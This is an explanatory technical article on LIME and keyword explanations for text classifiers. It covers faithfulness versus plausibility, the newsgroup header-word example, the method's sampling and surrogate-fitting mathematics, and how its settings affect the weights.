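# LIME and keyword explanations for text classifiers: how the keywords are chosen, whether they are faithful, and whether people understand them

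## What a keyword explanation says and how it can be judged

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes. It might separate spam from legitimate mail, favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, or messages by topic. Mathematically, it is a function *f* that takes a text *x* and returns a probability for each class. The probabilities add up to one, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. The function can be very hard to read. It may be the combined vote of a thousand decision trees, or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can see from those numbers why a particular email was classified as spam.

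A local explanation accounts for a model's output on one input rather than for the model as a whole. A keyword explanation is a local explanation in the form of a short list of words from the text, each with a numerical weight. A word with a positive weight pushes the classifier towards the class in question, and one with a negative weight pushes it away. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method for producing such lists for any classifier. LIME queries the classifier on altered copies of the text and fits a simple linear model to the outputs.

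### The newsgroup classifier

In one example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages labelled "Christianity" from those labelled "Atheism" by the individual words in each message. The messages came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of around 18,000 messages from twenty internet discussion groups. The classifier was a support vector machine, an older type than the neural networks that now dominate the field. It was right on 94% of the messages kept back from training. That figure alone could persuade someone to use the classifier, but the explanation of one of its predictions included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re".

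None of these words has anything to do with religion. But "posting" occurs in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those messages belong to the Atheism class, so a classifier that uses the word will do well on this collection.

The words come from the technical lines at the top of a message. One such line begins "NNTP-Posting-Host:", which a program splits at the hyphens into three words, and "Re" is the usual prefix in the subject line of a reply. According to *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a documentation page for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, such headers help to distinguish almost every group in the collection, not just these two. In an example on that page, removing headers, signatures and quoted passages from the test messages lowers the F-score of a simple classifier for four of the groups from 0.88 to 0.77 (the F-score combines two kinds of accuracy, and 1 is perfect).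 Ribeiro and colleagues report that when the headers are deleted, the classifier selects the names of frequent posters instead, which would be no more useful on texts from elsewhere.

What exactly does such a list claim? A blog post of April 2016 that accompanied the paper, *LIME*, gives a worked case on the same two groups, this time with a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees. For one message the forest put the probability of Atheism at 0.57. The word "Host" had a weight of about 0.14 and "NNTP" a weight of about 0.12. Read literally, the weights are predictions about what happens when someone deletes words:

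*f*(text without some keywords) ≈ *f*(text) − (sum of the weights of those keywords)

Removing both words should therefore lower the probability of Atheism to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the post reports a value close to that.

This claim applies only to one message and texts very like it. "Host" might carry a different weight in another message, and the claim has no bearing on whether atheists in general write "Host" more often than Christians do. Much of the confusion about keyword explanations comes from reading more into the weights than this.

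Someone who receives the list "Posting, Host, Re" can ask four different questions about it: whether it reflects what the classifier relied on, whether it looks like a good reason for the label, whether the reader understands what it shows, and whether anyone should trust the classifier. These questions are easy to confuse because people call an explanation "good" when the answer to any of them is yes, but in the newsgroup case the answers differ.

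### What LIME's authors required

Ribeiro and colleagues required an explanation to be *interpretable*, meaning that a person can understand from it how the input relates to the output. Whether they can depends on the person and on how much the explanation contains. If hundreds or thousands of words contribute to a prediction, no reader will take them in, even if every weight is visible. The explanation must also use terms that people understand. Many classifiers work on word embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent words, which would not help a reader. LIME therefore explains predictions by the presence or absence of words, whatever the classifier uses internally.

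They also required the explanation to be *locally faithful*, meaning that it must correspond to how the classifier behaves near the text being explained. They did not require it to be faithful everywhere, because only a complete description of the model could be. A word may matter much more, or much less, to one message than it does across the whole collection.

Finally, the method had to be *model-agnostic*. It treats the classifier as a black box, sending in texts and reading off probabilities, so it works on a support vector machine, a random forest or a neural network invented after 2016.

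These requirements conflict. A list of six words is easier to read than a list of six hundred but leaves more out. There are also patterns that no such list can express, however long. In the 2016 paper's example, a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro". Pointing to particular patches of a photograph will not explain the label, because the tone is in all of them. A list of words would presumably have the same problem explaining a text classifier that responded to word order.

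"Why Should I Trust You?" does not require an explanation to look sensible. If it did, the keywords "Posting", "Host" and "Re" would count as a failure of the method.

### Faithful and plausible

The two properties at issue are usually called faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. They complain that researchers often conflate the two, or measure one without saying which.

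The newsgroup list is very implausible, but there is decent evidence, though not proof, that it is faithful. The word counts show that "Posting" was a useful word for a classifier to learn, but not that this classifier learned it. The deletion check is more direct because it removes words and measures the change in probability, but it comes from the random forest in the blog post and covers only two words in one message. Together, they make it much more likely that the header words drove the predictions than that the list is an artifact of LIME.

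If another method had explained the same prediction with "God", "belief" and "atheists", most readers would have accepted the explanation. But if the classifier was in fact relying on the header, that list would have been plausible and unfaithful, and readers would not have noticed the fault. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this combination may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and who takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An unfaithful explanation does more harm here if it is convincing. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, start from the same distinction in their work on human-rights judgments, and point out that an unfaithful explanation can conceal biased or arbitrary reasoning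 by making it look principled.

The implausibility of "Posting, Host, Re" is a useful finding about the classifier only if the list is faithful. If LIME had produced those words by accident, their oddness would be evidence about LIME, not about the classifier. Faithfulness therefore needs a separate check, and asking people what they think of the list can't provide it, because their judgements measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and have no need of the explanation. Comparing the keywords with words that human annotators have marked as the reason for a label also measures plausibility, since the annotators mark what *ought* to decide the label. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) observes that training rewards whatever patterns predict the labels, and those need not match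 a human reading of the task.

Measuring whether explanations help people do their work does not show whether they are faithful, because an unfaithful explanation can also be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a hypothetical system that highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation, and they would make better decisions as a result. Yet the highlights would have no connection with how the classifier reached its output.

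In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) warns that if researchers keep the methods that score best with human judges, the field may drift over time towards explanations that match what users already believe, even where users are wrong. She separates *descriptive* explanations, which follow the model as closely as their format allows, from *persuasive* ones, which give up some of that closeness to suit the reader. On her definition, shortening an explanation makes it persuasive, even when nobody intends to mislead. That label seems a little harsh for a six-word list, but the limit on length does serve the reader.

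Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it agrees with the classifier's behaviour near one text, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg use the word for agreement with the classifier's reasoning. An assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg find underneath much of the literature connects the two meanings. It holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The assumption is false over a limited set of texts. A classifier that relies on "Posting" and one that relies on "Host" would agree on every message that contains the full header line, and only altered copies with one of the two words missing would distinguish them. Testing a classifier on altered texts therefore gives better evidence about its reasoning than observing it on ordinary ones, although the tests still measure only its behaviour.

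Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree. An explanation approximates the model and so loses information, which means there will always be some input where the two diverge. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose asking how faithful a method is for a given task, or even a single input, and whether that is enough for the purpose. This approach suits keyword explanations well because each one concerns a single input. It requires a measure of faithfulness, but researchers have not agreed on one. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that current measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

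### Understanding the list

A reader can find a keyword list implausible because it gives a bad reason or because the reader has not understood the reason. "Posting" illustrates both. Someone who has never seen a raw newsgroup message may think the word comes from the discussion and wonder what it has to do with atheism. Once this reader learns about the header line, it is clear what the classifier was responding to, but the word is still a terrible reason for calling a text atheist.

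Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) took up this gap in a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. They studied classifiers built in two stages, where one component selects some words from the text and another makes the prediction from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the second component receives nothing else. But the selection can carry information in a way no reader would guess. The first component might, for instance, mark words near the beginning of the text for one class and words near the end for another. To test whether this could happen, Jacovi and Goldberg gave a separate model only the positions of the selected words and had it guess the classifier's decision. On a collection of news stories in four classes, where chance is 25%, it guessed right between 35% and 42% of the time, depending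 on the system. They note that this does not prove the second component uses the pattern, only that the design does not rule it out.

LIME builds its list after the classifier has made its prediction, so this back channel does not exist. The lesson still applies, because readers interpret any list of words in their own way. Some will read the keywords as a summary of everything the classifier considered, and others as evidence for a decision that may also have depended on other words. The first reading is usually wrong when the list is limited to six words, even though the list itself may be faithful. On plausibility, Jacovi and Goldberg conclude in the same paper that readers need to be able to follow the steps the model took, and can then decide for themselves whether those steps are sensible.

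### Two kinds of trust

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. They illustrate the first with a doctor whose software predicts flu. The explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it, and the doctor can use prior knowledge of flu to accept or reject the prediction.

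People usually judge whether to trust a model as a whole by its accuracy on held-out data, and the newsgroup case shows how that can fail. The held-out messages came from the same collection as the training messages and had the same headers. *LIME* reports that "Posting" appears in 21.6% of the training messages and almost 20% of the test messages, and that only two of those messages in each set are from the Christianity class. Testing on more messages from the same source would have kept producing good scores. The 2016 paper mentions a similar medical case, in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis in both the training and the validation data. A keyword list with the ID number at the top would make the problem obvious.

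Whether the newsgroup classifier deserves trust depends on what it is used for. Its 94% accuracy is a good estimate of how well it would sort more messages from the same archive, headers included, and "Posting" is strong evidence there. But the classifier is nearly useless for telling Christian from atheist writing anywhere else. Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each side, and it classified 57.3% of them correctly, when chance would give 50%. They also found that people with no training in machine learning could usually pick the better of two newsgroup classifiers after looking at explanations.

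A single list could not have settled the matter, though, because it covers one message, and the header might have played a part in that message alone. The list raised the suspicion, and counting how often the word occurs in each class provided the evidence against the classifier. A sensible list is even weaker evidence that a classifier is sound, since it gives little assurance about the next message. The 2016 paper therefore proposes that anyone judging a whole model look at several explanations, chosen to cover the words that matter across many texts.

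Even faithful keyword lists leave some questions about trust unanswered. El Kacemi and colleagues fine-tuned a neural classifier on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, with and without a penalty meant to weaken stereotyped associations. The penalty did not reduce the differences in how the classifier treated demographic groups, but it did change the explanations, which came from SHAP, another method for weighting words. In all five training runs, the top-weighted words on their own reproduced the prediction less well than without the penalty. The change in the explanations therefore did not indicate a change in fairness, and El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that fairness has to be measured directly.

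## How LIME chooses keywords for one prediction

LIME makes altered copies of the text, usually several thousand, and queries the classifier on each one. It then fits a simple linear model, called the surrogate, to the classifier's outputs. The surrogate's coefficients are the weights in the keyword list.

### Making the perturbed texts

LIME first lists the *d* distinct words in the text. Any altered copy can then be described by a row of *d* ones and zeros, with a one for each word that remains and a zero for each word that was removed. Ribeiro and colleagues write *x* for the original text and *x′* for its row, which is all ones. An altered copy, or perturbed text, is *z*, and its row is *z′*. The classifier receives *z* in whatever form it needs, while the surrogate uses only *z′*.

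LIME can remove several words from a text at once, although people often describe it as removing words one at a time and noting how far the probability falls. For each perturbed text, LIME's original Python package draws a whole number from 1 to *d*, the number of distinct words in the original text, with every number equally likely. It then removes that many distinct words at random, so a perturbed text loses slightly more than half of its distinct words on average. For the sentence "I hate this movie", the 2016 blog post gives "I hate movie", "I this movie", "I movie" and "I hate" as examples. The last two have each lost two words.

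LIME rarely deletes just one word from a longer text. If a text has 100 distinct words, only one perturbed text in a hundred lacks exactly one word, and a particular word is the only one missing about once in 10,000 draws. The package makes 5,000 perturbed texts by default, so it will probably never query the classifier on the message with only the word "Host" removed.

Removing several words together can reveal effects that single deletions miss. If a review contains both "terrible" and "awful", the classifier may be just as confident when only one is removed, so the pair's importance shows only when both are gone. The drawback is that a word's weight describes its average effect across many altered copies of the text, most of which nobody would write, rather than the effect of deleting that word alone.

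LIME's handling of repeated words depends on an option called "bow", for "bag of words", which the documentation says is on by default. With it on, LIME removes all occurrences of a word together and gives them one shared weight. If the option is turned off, each position in the text gets its own weight, so "good" can matter in the first sentence but not in the fifth. LIME also then replaces removed words with the placeholder "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting them, which keeps the other words in their positions.

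The documentation advises switching "bow" off only if the classifier uses word order. Neural networks that read words in sequence do use it, so by this advice their users should change the default. Software built on the package may already have changed it. For example, the explanation library DIANNA has the option off by default (*Source code for lime_text*). Two people who both say they "ran LIME with default settings" may therefore have queried their classifiers on different texts.

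### Weighting each perturbed text by closeness

For each perturbed text *z*, the classifier returns *f*(*z*), the probability of the class being explained. If there are more than two classes, LIME explains each one separately. By default, the package explains class number 1, even if the classifier predicted a different class, so it helps to check which class a positive weight supports.

Querying the classifier takes up most of the running time, which therefore depends on its speed and the number of perturbed texts, not on the size of the training collection. Ribeiro and colleagues report that 5,000 queries to a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

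LIME then gives each perturbed text a closeness score, so that a copy with most of its words intact counts for more than a copy with hardly any. The formula in the 2016 paper is an exponential kernel:

π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

Here *D* is the distance between the original and the perturbed text, and σ is the neighbourhood width. The score is 1 at distance zero and falls towards 0 as the distance grows, faster when σ is smaller. For text, the paper suggests cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two rows of numbers. This distance is 0 when the rows point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

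The package measures this distance between the rows of ones and zeros, not between the texts as the classifier represents them. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, a mathematical study of the package's default procedure, point out that the score then depends only on how many words are missing. If *s* of the *d* words are gone, the distance is

*D* = 1 − √(1 − *s*/*d*)

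In LIME's distance measure, removing "not" changes a text exactly as much as removing "the", even though removing "not" may reverse the meaning. With the default kernel width, a text that has lost a tenth of its words gets a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half gets 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths gets 0.02. The neighbourhood LIME calls "local" therefore includes texts that differ substantially from the original.

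Anyone who wants to reproduce the scores should note a difference in notation. The package multiplies the distance by 100, sets the width to 25 and takes the square root of the exponential. In unscaled distances this amounts to

π(*z*) = exp(−*D*² / (2 × 0.25²))

which corresponds to σ ≈ 0.35 in the paper's formula. A homemade version that uses a width of 25 without multiplying the distance by 100 will give every perturbed text a score of almost exactly 1, and the method will stop being local at all.

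### Fitting the surrogate

The surrogate *g* is a sum. It starts from an intercept *w*₀ and adds the weight of every word that is present:

*g*(*z′*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z′*₁ + … + *w*<sub>d</sub>*z′*<sub>d</sub>

(The paper's version has no separate intercept, but the package fits one.) LIME looks for weights that bring *g* close to the classifier's outputs, and measures the misfit with a weighted squared loss:

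*L*(*f*, *g*, π) = Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))²

The sum runs over all the perturbed texts. Each term is the squared gap between the classifier's probability and the surrogate's, multiplied by the closeness score. The complete objective adds a charge for complexity:

ξ(*x*) = the *g* in *G* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

ξ(*x*) is the explanation of text *x*, *G* is the set of surrogates under consideration (here, all linear ones), and Ω(*g*) measures how complicated a surrogate is. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues make Ω a hard limit. It is zero if at most *K* words have a weight other than zero, and infinite otherwise, so no surrogate with more than *K* keywords can win.

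The limit makes the problem very hard to solve exactly. Choosing the best six words out of 100 would mean comparing about 1.2 billion combinations, so the paper and the package each use a different shortcut to choose the words, then fit the weights.

| Step | 2016 paper | Python package, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Number of keywords | a constant *K* | 10 |
| Choosing the words | Lasso | forward selection for up to 6 keywords, highest weights for more |
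| Fitting the final weights | least squares | ridge regression |

Lasso is a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights, which forces most of them to exactly zero. As the penalty is relaxed, words enter the formula gradually, and the paper's method keeps the first *K*. Forward selection begins with no words and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the fit, which gets slow when the list is long. The "highest weights" rule fits a surrogate with every word and keeps those with the largest absolute weights. Since the default is ten keywords, the package's default settings use this last rule, which does not appear in the paper. Users can still select lasso instead.

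Ridge regression adds a small penalty on the squares of the weights. Mardaoui and Garreau argue that the penalty hardly matters in LIME, because the loss grows with the number of perturbed texts and the penalty only with the number of words. With 5,000 texts and a few dozen words, the result is nearly the same as ordinary least squares. The choice of which words to keep in the regression matters more, because the kept words' weights then include part of the effect of the words left out.

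### A worked example: "not good film"

A three-word text is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a classifier of film reviews gives "not good film" a probability of 0.2 of being positive. It ignores the word "film" completely and responds to the other two words as follows:

- both "not" and "good": 0.2
- "good" without "not": 0.9
- "not" without "good": 0.3
- neither: 0.5

For a three-word text, LIME removes one, two or all three words with equal probability. There are three ways to remove one word and three ways to remove two, so each of those six perturbed texts has probability 1/9. There is only one way to remove all three, so a third of all queries to the classifier use the empty text.

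With one word removed, the distance is 1 − √(2/3) = 0.1835. Squaring this and dividing by 2 × 0.25² = 0.125 gives 0.269, so the closeness score is exp(−0.269) = 0.764. The score is 0.240 with two words removed and 0.0003 for the empty text, which therefore has almost no effect even though it appears so often.

| Text | Classifier | Chance of being drawn | Closeness | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
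| good film | 0.9 | 1/9 | 0.764 | 0.86 |
| not film | 0.3 | 1/9 | 0.764 | 0.26 |
| not good | 0.2 | 1/9 | 0.764 | 0.28 |
| not | 0.3 | 1/9 | 0.240 | 0.17 |
| good | 0.9 | 1/9 | 0.240 | 0.77 |
| film | 0.5 | 1/9 | 0.240 | 0.75 |
| (empty) | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.0003 | 0.67 |
| not good film | 0.2 | included once | 1 | 0.37 |

To find the surrogate, assume many samples and no word selection, and write *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ for the weights of "not", "good" and "film". A perturbed text's influence on the fit is its chance of being drawn times its closeness. Least squares chooses the weights so that the errors, multiplied by these influences, cancel out over all the perturbed texts, and also over the texts that contain "not", those that contain "good" and those that contain "film". That gives four equations (with every influence multiplied by 9 to clear the fractions):

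3.0111 *w*₀ + 1.7672 (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃) = 1.4771

1.7672 *w*₀ + 1.7672 *w*₁ + 0.7638 (*w*₂ + *w*₃) = 0.4538

1.7672 *w*₀ + 1.7672 *w*₂ + 0.7638 (*w*₁ + *w*₃) = 1.0558

1.7672 *w*₀ + 1.7672 *w*₃ + 0.7638 (*w*₁ + *w*₂) = 1.0364

The number 3.0111 is the total influence of all seven perturbed texts, 1.7672 is the total influence of the texts that contain any given word, and 0.7638 is the influence of the one text that contains any given pair of words. The sums on the right are the same, except that each text's influence is multiplied by the classifier's output for that text.

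Subtracting the second equation from the third gives *w*₂ − *w*₁ = 0.600, and subtracting the fourth from the third gives *w*₂ − *w*₃ = 0.019. Putting these into the first two equations yields

- intercept: 0.67
- "not": −0.49
- "good": +0.11
- "film": +0.09

LIME correctly gives the largest weight to "not", the word that makes this review negative, and a reader would learn this from the list. The other weights need more careful reading.

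### Why an ignored word gets a weight

The classifier pays no attention to "film", yet "film" has almost the same weight as "good". This is not sampling noise, since the calculation assumes unlimited samples. To see where the weight comes from, write the classifier as a formula, where "not" and "good" stand for 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent:

*f* = 0.5 − 0.2 × not + 0.4 × good − 0.5 × (not × good)

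A linear surrogate can match the first three terms exactly but not the last, which applies only when "not" and "good" are both present. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that, with enough samples and no word selection, the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, so the last term can be fitted separately. Its best linear approximation adds 0.17 to the intercept, subtracts 0.29 from the weights of both "not" and "good", and gives "film" +0.09.

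"Film" gets this share because the text is so short. A perturbed text that keeps both "not" and "good" must be missing "film", or it would be the original. The low probability of 0.2 therefore appears among the perturbed texts only when "film" is missing, and least squares attributes the difference to "film". This effect is much weaker in longer texts. For classifiers built from the presence or absence of particular words, Mardaoui and Garreau show that when the neighbourhood is wide, the weights of words the classifier ignores shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*d*. In an explanation of a very short text, small weights may therefore belong to words the classifier ignores.

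The surrogate also gives the full text a probability of 0.37, while the classifier gives it 0.2. LIME doesn't require the two to agree on the text being explained. The package includes the original text only once among its samples, with a closeness of 1. The other 4,999 texts in this example have a combined closeness of around 1,670, so the original has almost no influence on its own explanation.

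Users can check for this because the package returns the surrogate's prediction for the original text and a score called *R*². This score is the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate accounts for, computed on the perturbed texts and weighted by their closeness scores. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users such an estimate. Both figures are worth checking, because in the example *R*² is a reassuring 0.89 or so, but the surrogate is off by 0.17 on the original text.

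The weight of "good" is harder to interpret. It implies that removing "good" should lower the probability by about 0.11, but removing it from the full text raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.3. This happens because the weight is an average over texts with and without "not". Adding "good" raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 when "not" is absent, but lowers it from 0.3 to 0.2 when "not" is present. Other methods weight the words differently, but any single number for "good" has to combine these two effects. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

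Word selection changes the weights again. If the user asks for two keywords, the package chooses "not" and "good", the two words the classifier uses, and fits the surrogate without "film". The weight of "not" becomes −0.55, and the weight of "good" halves to +0.05.

### What the weights mean for simple classifiers

"Not good film" is a difficult case for LIME, chosen because it is short. Mardaoui and Garreau also studied classifiers simple enough for everyone to agree on the right explanation, and LIME does well on these. If a classifier outputs 1 when a certain word is present and 0 when it is absent, LIME gives that word a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0.

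Another test applied LIME to a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". On a review with 35 distinct words, the three words in the rule received high weights and the rest received weights near zero. "Food", which can decide the outcome alone, received a higher weight than the other two. Over 100 runs with default settings, the LIME package's weights agreed well with the theoretical values.

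Many older text classifiers are linear. They multiply each word's TF-IDF score, which is high if the word is frequent in the text and rare in the collection, by a learned coefficient and add up the results. For such a classifier, a word's LIME weight is about 1.36 times its coefficient times its TF-IDF score. The constant doesn't affect the ranking, so the keywords are the words that contributed most to the sum. Mardaoui and Garreau derived this formula for a very wide neighbourhood, but it also matched their experiments at the default width.

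When the neighbourhood is very wide, a word's weight is approximately proportional to the difference between two averages, whatever the classifier. The first is the classifier's average output over perturbed texts that contain the word, and the second is the same average for a typical other word in the text. A positive weight therefore means that perturbed texts containing the word score higher, on average, than those containing a typical other word. This is a weaker claim than "the classifier needed this word", as the case of "good" shows.

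These results show that LIME works in cases where the right answer is already known, but not that it works on a large neural network. They also don't cover word selection.

### Checking the weights on a newsgroup message

A tutorial notebook for the package runs the same kind of deletion check as the blog post, again with a random forest trained on the atheism and Christianity newsgroups, and prints the exact figures. For one test message the forest gives a probability of 0.414 for Christianity, so it correctly predicts atheism. The notebook asks for six keywords, and their weights towards Christianity are:

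| Keyword | Weight |
|---|---|
| Posting | −0.157 |
| Host | −0.132 |
| NNTP | −0.097 |
| edu | −0.051 |
| have | −0.011 |
| There | −0.010 |

LIME's surrogate model predicts that deleting the header words "Posting" and "Host" will raise the probability of Christianity by 0.157 + 0.132 = 0.29, to about 0.70. Deleting them actually raises it by 0.27, to 0.684, which reverses the classifier's prediction. The surrogate's estimate was off by about 0.02.

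(The commentary in the notebook gives the predicted rise as 0.27 too, but that is not what the printed weights add up to. It may be left over from an earlier run.)

The prediction probably works better here than for "not good film" because the header words push the forest in the same direction and none of them reverses the meaning of another. But this is only one message and one pair of words, and the notebook deletes words slightly differently from LIME. The notebook sets the two words' TF-IDF scores to zero and leaves every other score unchanged. LIME deletes the words from the text, which raises the remaining scores because the program rescales each text's scores to a fixed overall length. A stricter check would delete the words from the message and run the shortened message through the whole classifier.

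The check also gives a rough idea of when a weight is too small to mean much. "Have" and "There" have weights of about 0.01, half the size of the error on the two strongest keywords. They are in the list because the notebook sets its length to six words, and it would be unwise to draw conclusions about atheists from them.

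## Setting the sample size, the neighbourhood width and the number of keywords

The sample size *n* is the number of perturbed texts LIME makes (5,000 by default), and it mostly affects how much the weights vary between runs. The neighbourhood width, which Mardaoui and Garreau write as ν (0.25 by default, or 25 in the package's units), affects what the weights mean. The number of keywords *K* (10 by default) limits how much of the result a reader sees.

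### What the weights settle on

Mardaoui and Garreau prove that as LIME samples more perturbed texts to explain a prediction, the weights converge to fixed values that depend only on the classifier, the text and LIME's settings. Differences between runs on the same text with the same settings are therefore sampling noise, which more queries will reduce. Runs with different neighbourhood widths may converge to different weights, and more queries will not remove that difference.

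One of the simple cases for which they worked out the settled values is the linear classifier on TF-IDF scores, with its factor of 1.36. TF-IDF stands for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". The score starts from the number of times the word occurs in the text and multiplies it by

ln((*N* + 1) / (*N*<sub>w</sub> + 1)) + 1

where *N* is the number of texts in the collection and *N*<sub>w</sub> is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 messages, this factor is 1.01 for a word found in 990 of them and 5.51 for a word found in ten. The program then divides all the scores in a text by one number, so that their squares add up to 1.

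The 1.36 comes from that rescaling, which raises the remaining scores when LIME deletes words. In perturbed texts that still contain a given word, the word's score averages about 1.22 times its original value, and this inflates its weight. For example, a word with a coefficient of 0.5 and a score of 0.2 contributes 0.10 to the classifier's output on the original text, but LIME gives it a weight of about 0.14.

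In theory, the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. Mardaoui and Garreau found that this also held for two random forests, apart from sampling noise. The rule implies that the settled explanation of a forest that averages its trees is the average of the trees' explanations. But when LIME selects keywords, it may choose different ones for each model, and the sums no longer match. A user who wants to rely on the theory can turn selection off by setting the package's "feature_selection" option to "none".

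### How many perturbed texts are enough

Mardaoui and Garreau's proof comes with a sample size that guarantees weights close to the settled values. Leaving out constants and the precision required, it grows with

*d*⁹ × exp(10/ν²)

where *d* is the number of distinct words in the text. At the default width the second factor is exp(160), or about 3 × 10⁶⁹. For a text of 30 distinct words the first is about 2 × 10¹³. Nobody could run that many queries, so the guarantee cannot justify the default of 5,000. It doesn't show that 5,000 is too few either, because the formula gives a number that is always sufficient, and far fewer may do.

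Their experiments are better evidence. They ran LIME 100 times at each setting on a Yelp review with 29 distinct words, with a small decision tree and a linear model as classifiers. The weights varied widely with 50 perturbed texts but clustered closely around the theoretical values with 8,000, and the default of 5,000 also did well. Using a longer text made no visible difference, although the paper gives that text's vocabulary as 52 words in one place and 537 in another.

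The sample size is harder to set for neural networks. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, explained the predictions of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT with sample sizes from 1,000 to 7,000, and compared each explanation with the one from 5,000 samples. The average similarity was 82% and 84% on two collections of texts and 71.5% on the third, a set of IMDB film reviews. Similarity was lower for longer texts. On the film reviews, small changes in the sample size altered the explanation considerably when the sample size was below 4,000. Each new sample size also meant a new random draw, so the study doesn't separate the two effects, but neither would have mattered much if the weights had settled. For a neural network and a text of several hundred words, 5,000 samples looks like a starting point that needs checking.

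Sampling error usually shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many queries.

Very short texts don't need random sampling. A text with 12 distinct words has only 4,095 altered copies, including the empty one. A modified version of LIME could query the classifier once on each copy, then weight each copy by its closeness to the original text and its chance of being drawn. This would give exactly the weights that LIME settles on as the sample grows, with fewer queries than the default.

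### Measuring the variation between runs

One way to check whether the sample size is large enough is to run LIME ten or twenty times with different random seeds, keeping everything else fixed, and compare the top *K* words. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, which is the number of words two lists share divided by the number of distinct words across both. If two six-word lists differ by one word, they share five of seven distinct words, so the index drops from 1 to 5/7, or about 0.71.

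The Jaccard index ignores the order, weights and signs of the keywords. For example, it doesn't detect when a word appears in every list but has a positive weight in half of them and a negative weight in the rest. It helps to compute the index for the top word, the top two and so on, and to note the range of each word's weight.

Another approach is to run LIME repeatedly and count how often it selects each word. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran it 100 times on each newsgroup message they tested, using a naive Bayes classifier, an older and simpler kind of model. For one message about cryptography, the top three words were "crypto", "Sternlight" and "netcom" every time. For messages from the Christianity and Atheism groups, they asked for six words, and the selection could change from run to run.

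Zhang and colleagues considered the cryptography keywords relevant and thought they made the classifier look credible. That seems generous, because Sternlight is a surname and Netcom was an internet provider, so at least two of the three words may identify a frequent poster rather than the subject. The list's stability only shows that LIME used enough samples for this message.

The simplest way to get the same list every time is to fix the random seed, which *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) suggests along with deterministic sampling. A fixed seed makes a result reproducible, which is useful in a published report or an audit, but it does not reduce the noise. A different seed would still give a different list. Fixing the seed hides this variation, so it should be measured first.

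### Choosing the neighbourhood width

The closeness scores change with the width, as these values from the package's formula show:

| Width ν | A tenth of the words removed | Half removed | Nine tenths removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 (default) | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the neighbourhood width, and find the default unsatisfactory in many respects. In one of their experiments, the word "came" had a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. Two users who chose different widths could therefore report opposite effects for "came" without either making a mistake.

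The classifier from the "not good film" example, where "good" raises the output only if "not" is absent, shows how this can happen. If the two words appear in a long text whose other words the classifier ignores, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas give "good" a settled weight of about +0.15 when the neighbourhood is very wide, +0.08 at the default width, almost exactly zero at 0.10 and −0.04 at 0.05. The weight changes because nearly every text that counts in a narrow neighbourhood still contains "not", while many in a wide one have lost it, and in those "good" raises the output.

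A narrow width therefore comes closer to what most people mean by explaining *this* text. Zhang and colleagues found some support for using one on artificial numerical data, where they knew which features mattered near each point. With its default settings, LIME tended to pick features that mattered across the whole data set. When they sampled ten times closer to one of the points, LIME picked the features that mattered there. LIME samples text differently, so this result only suggests what might happen with words.

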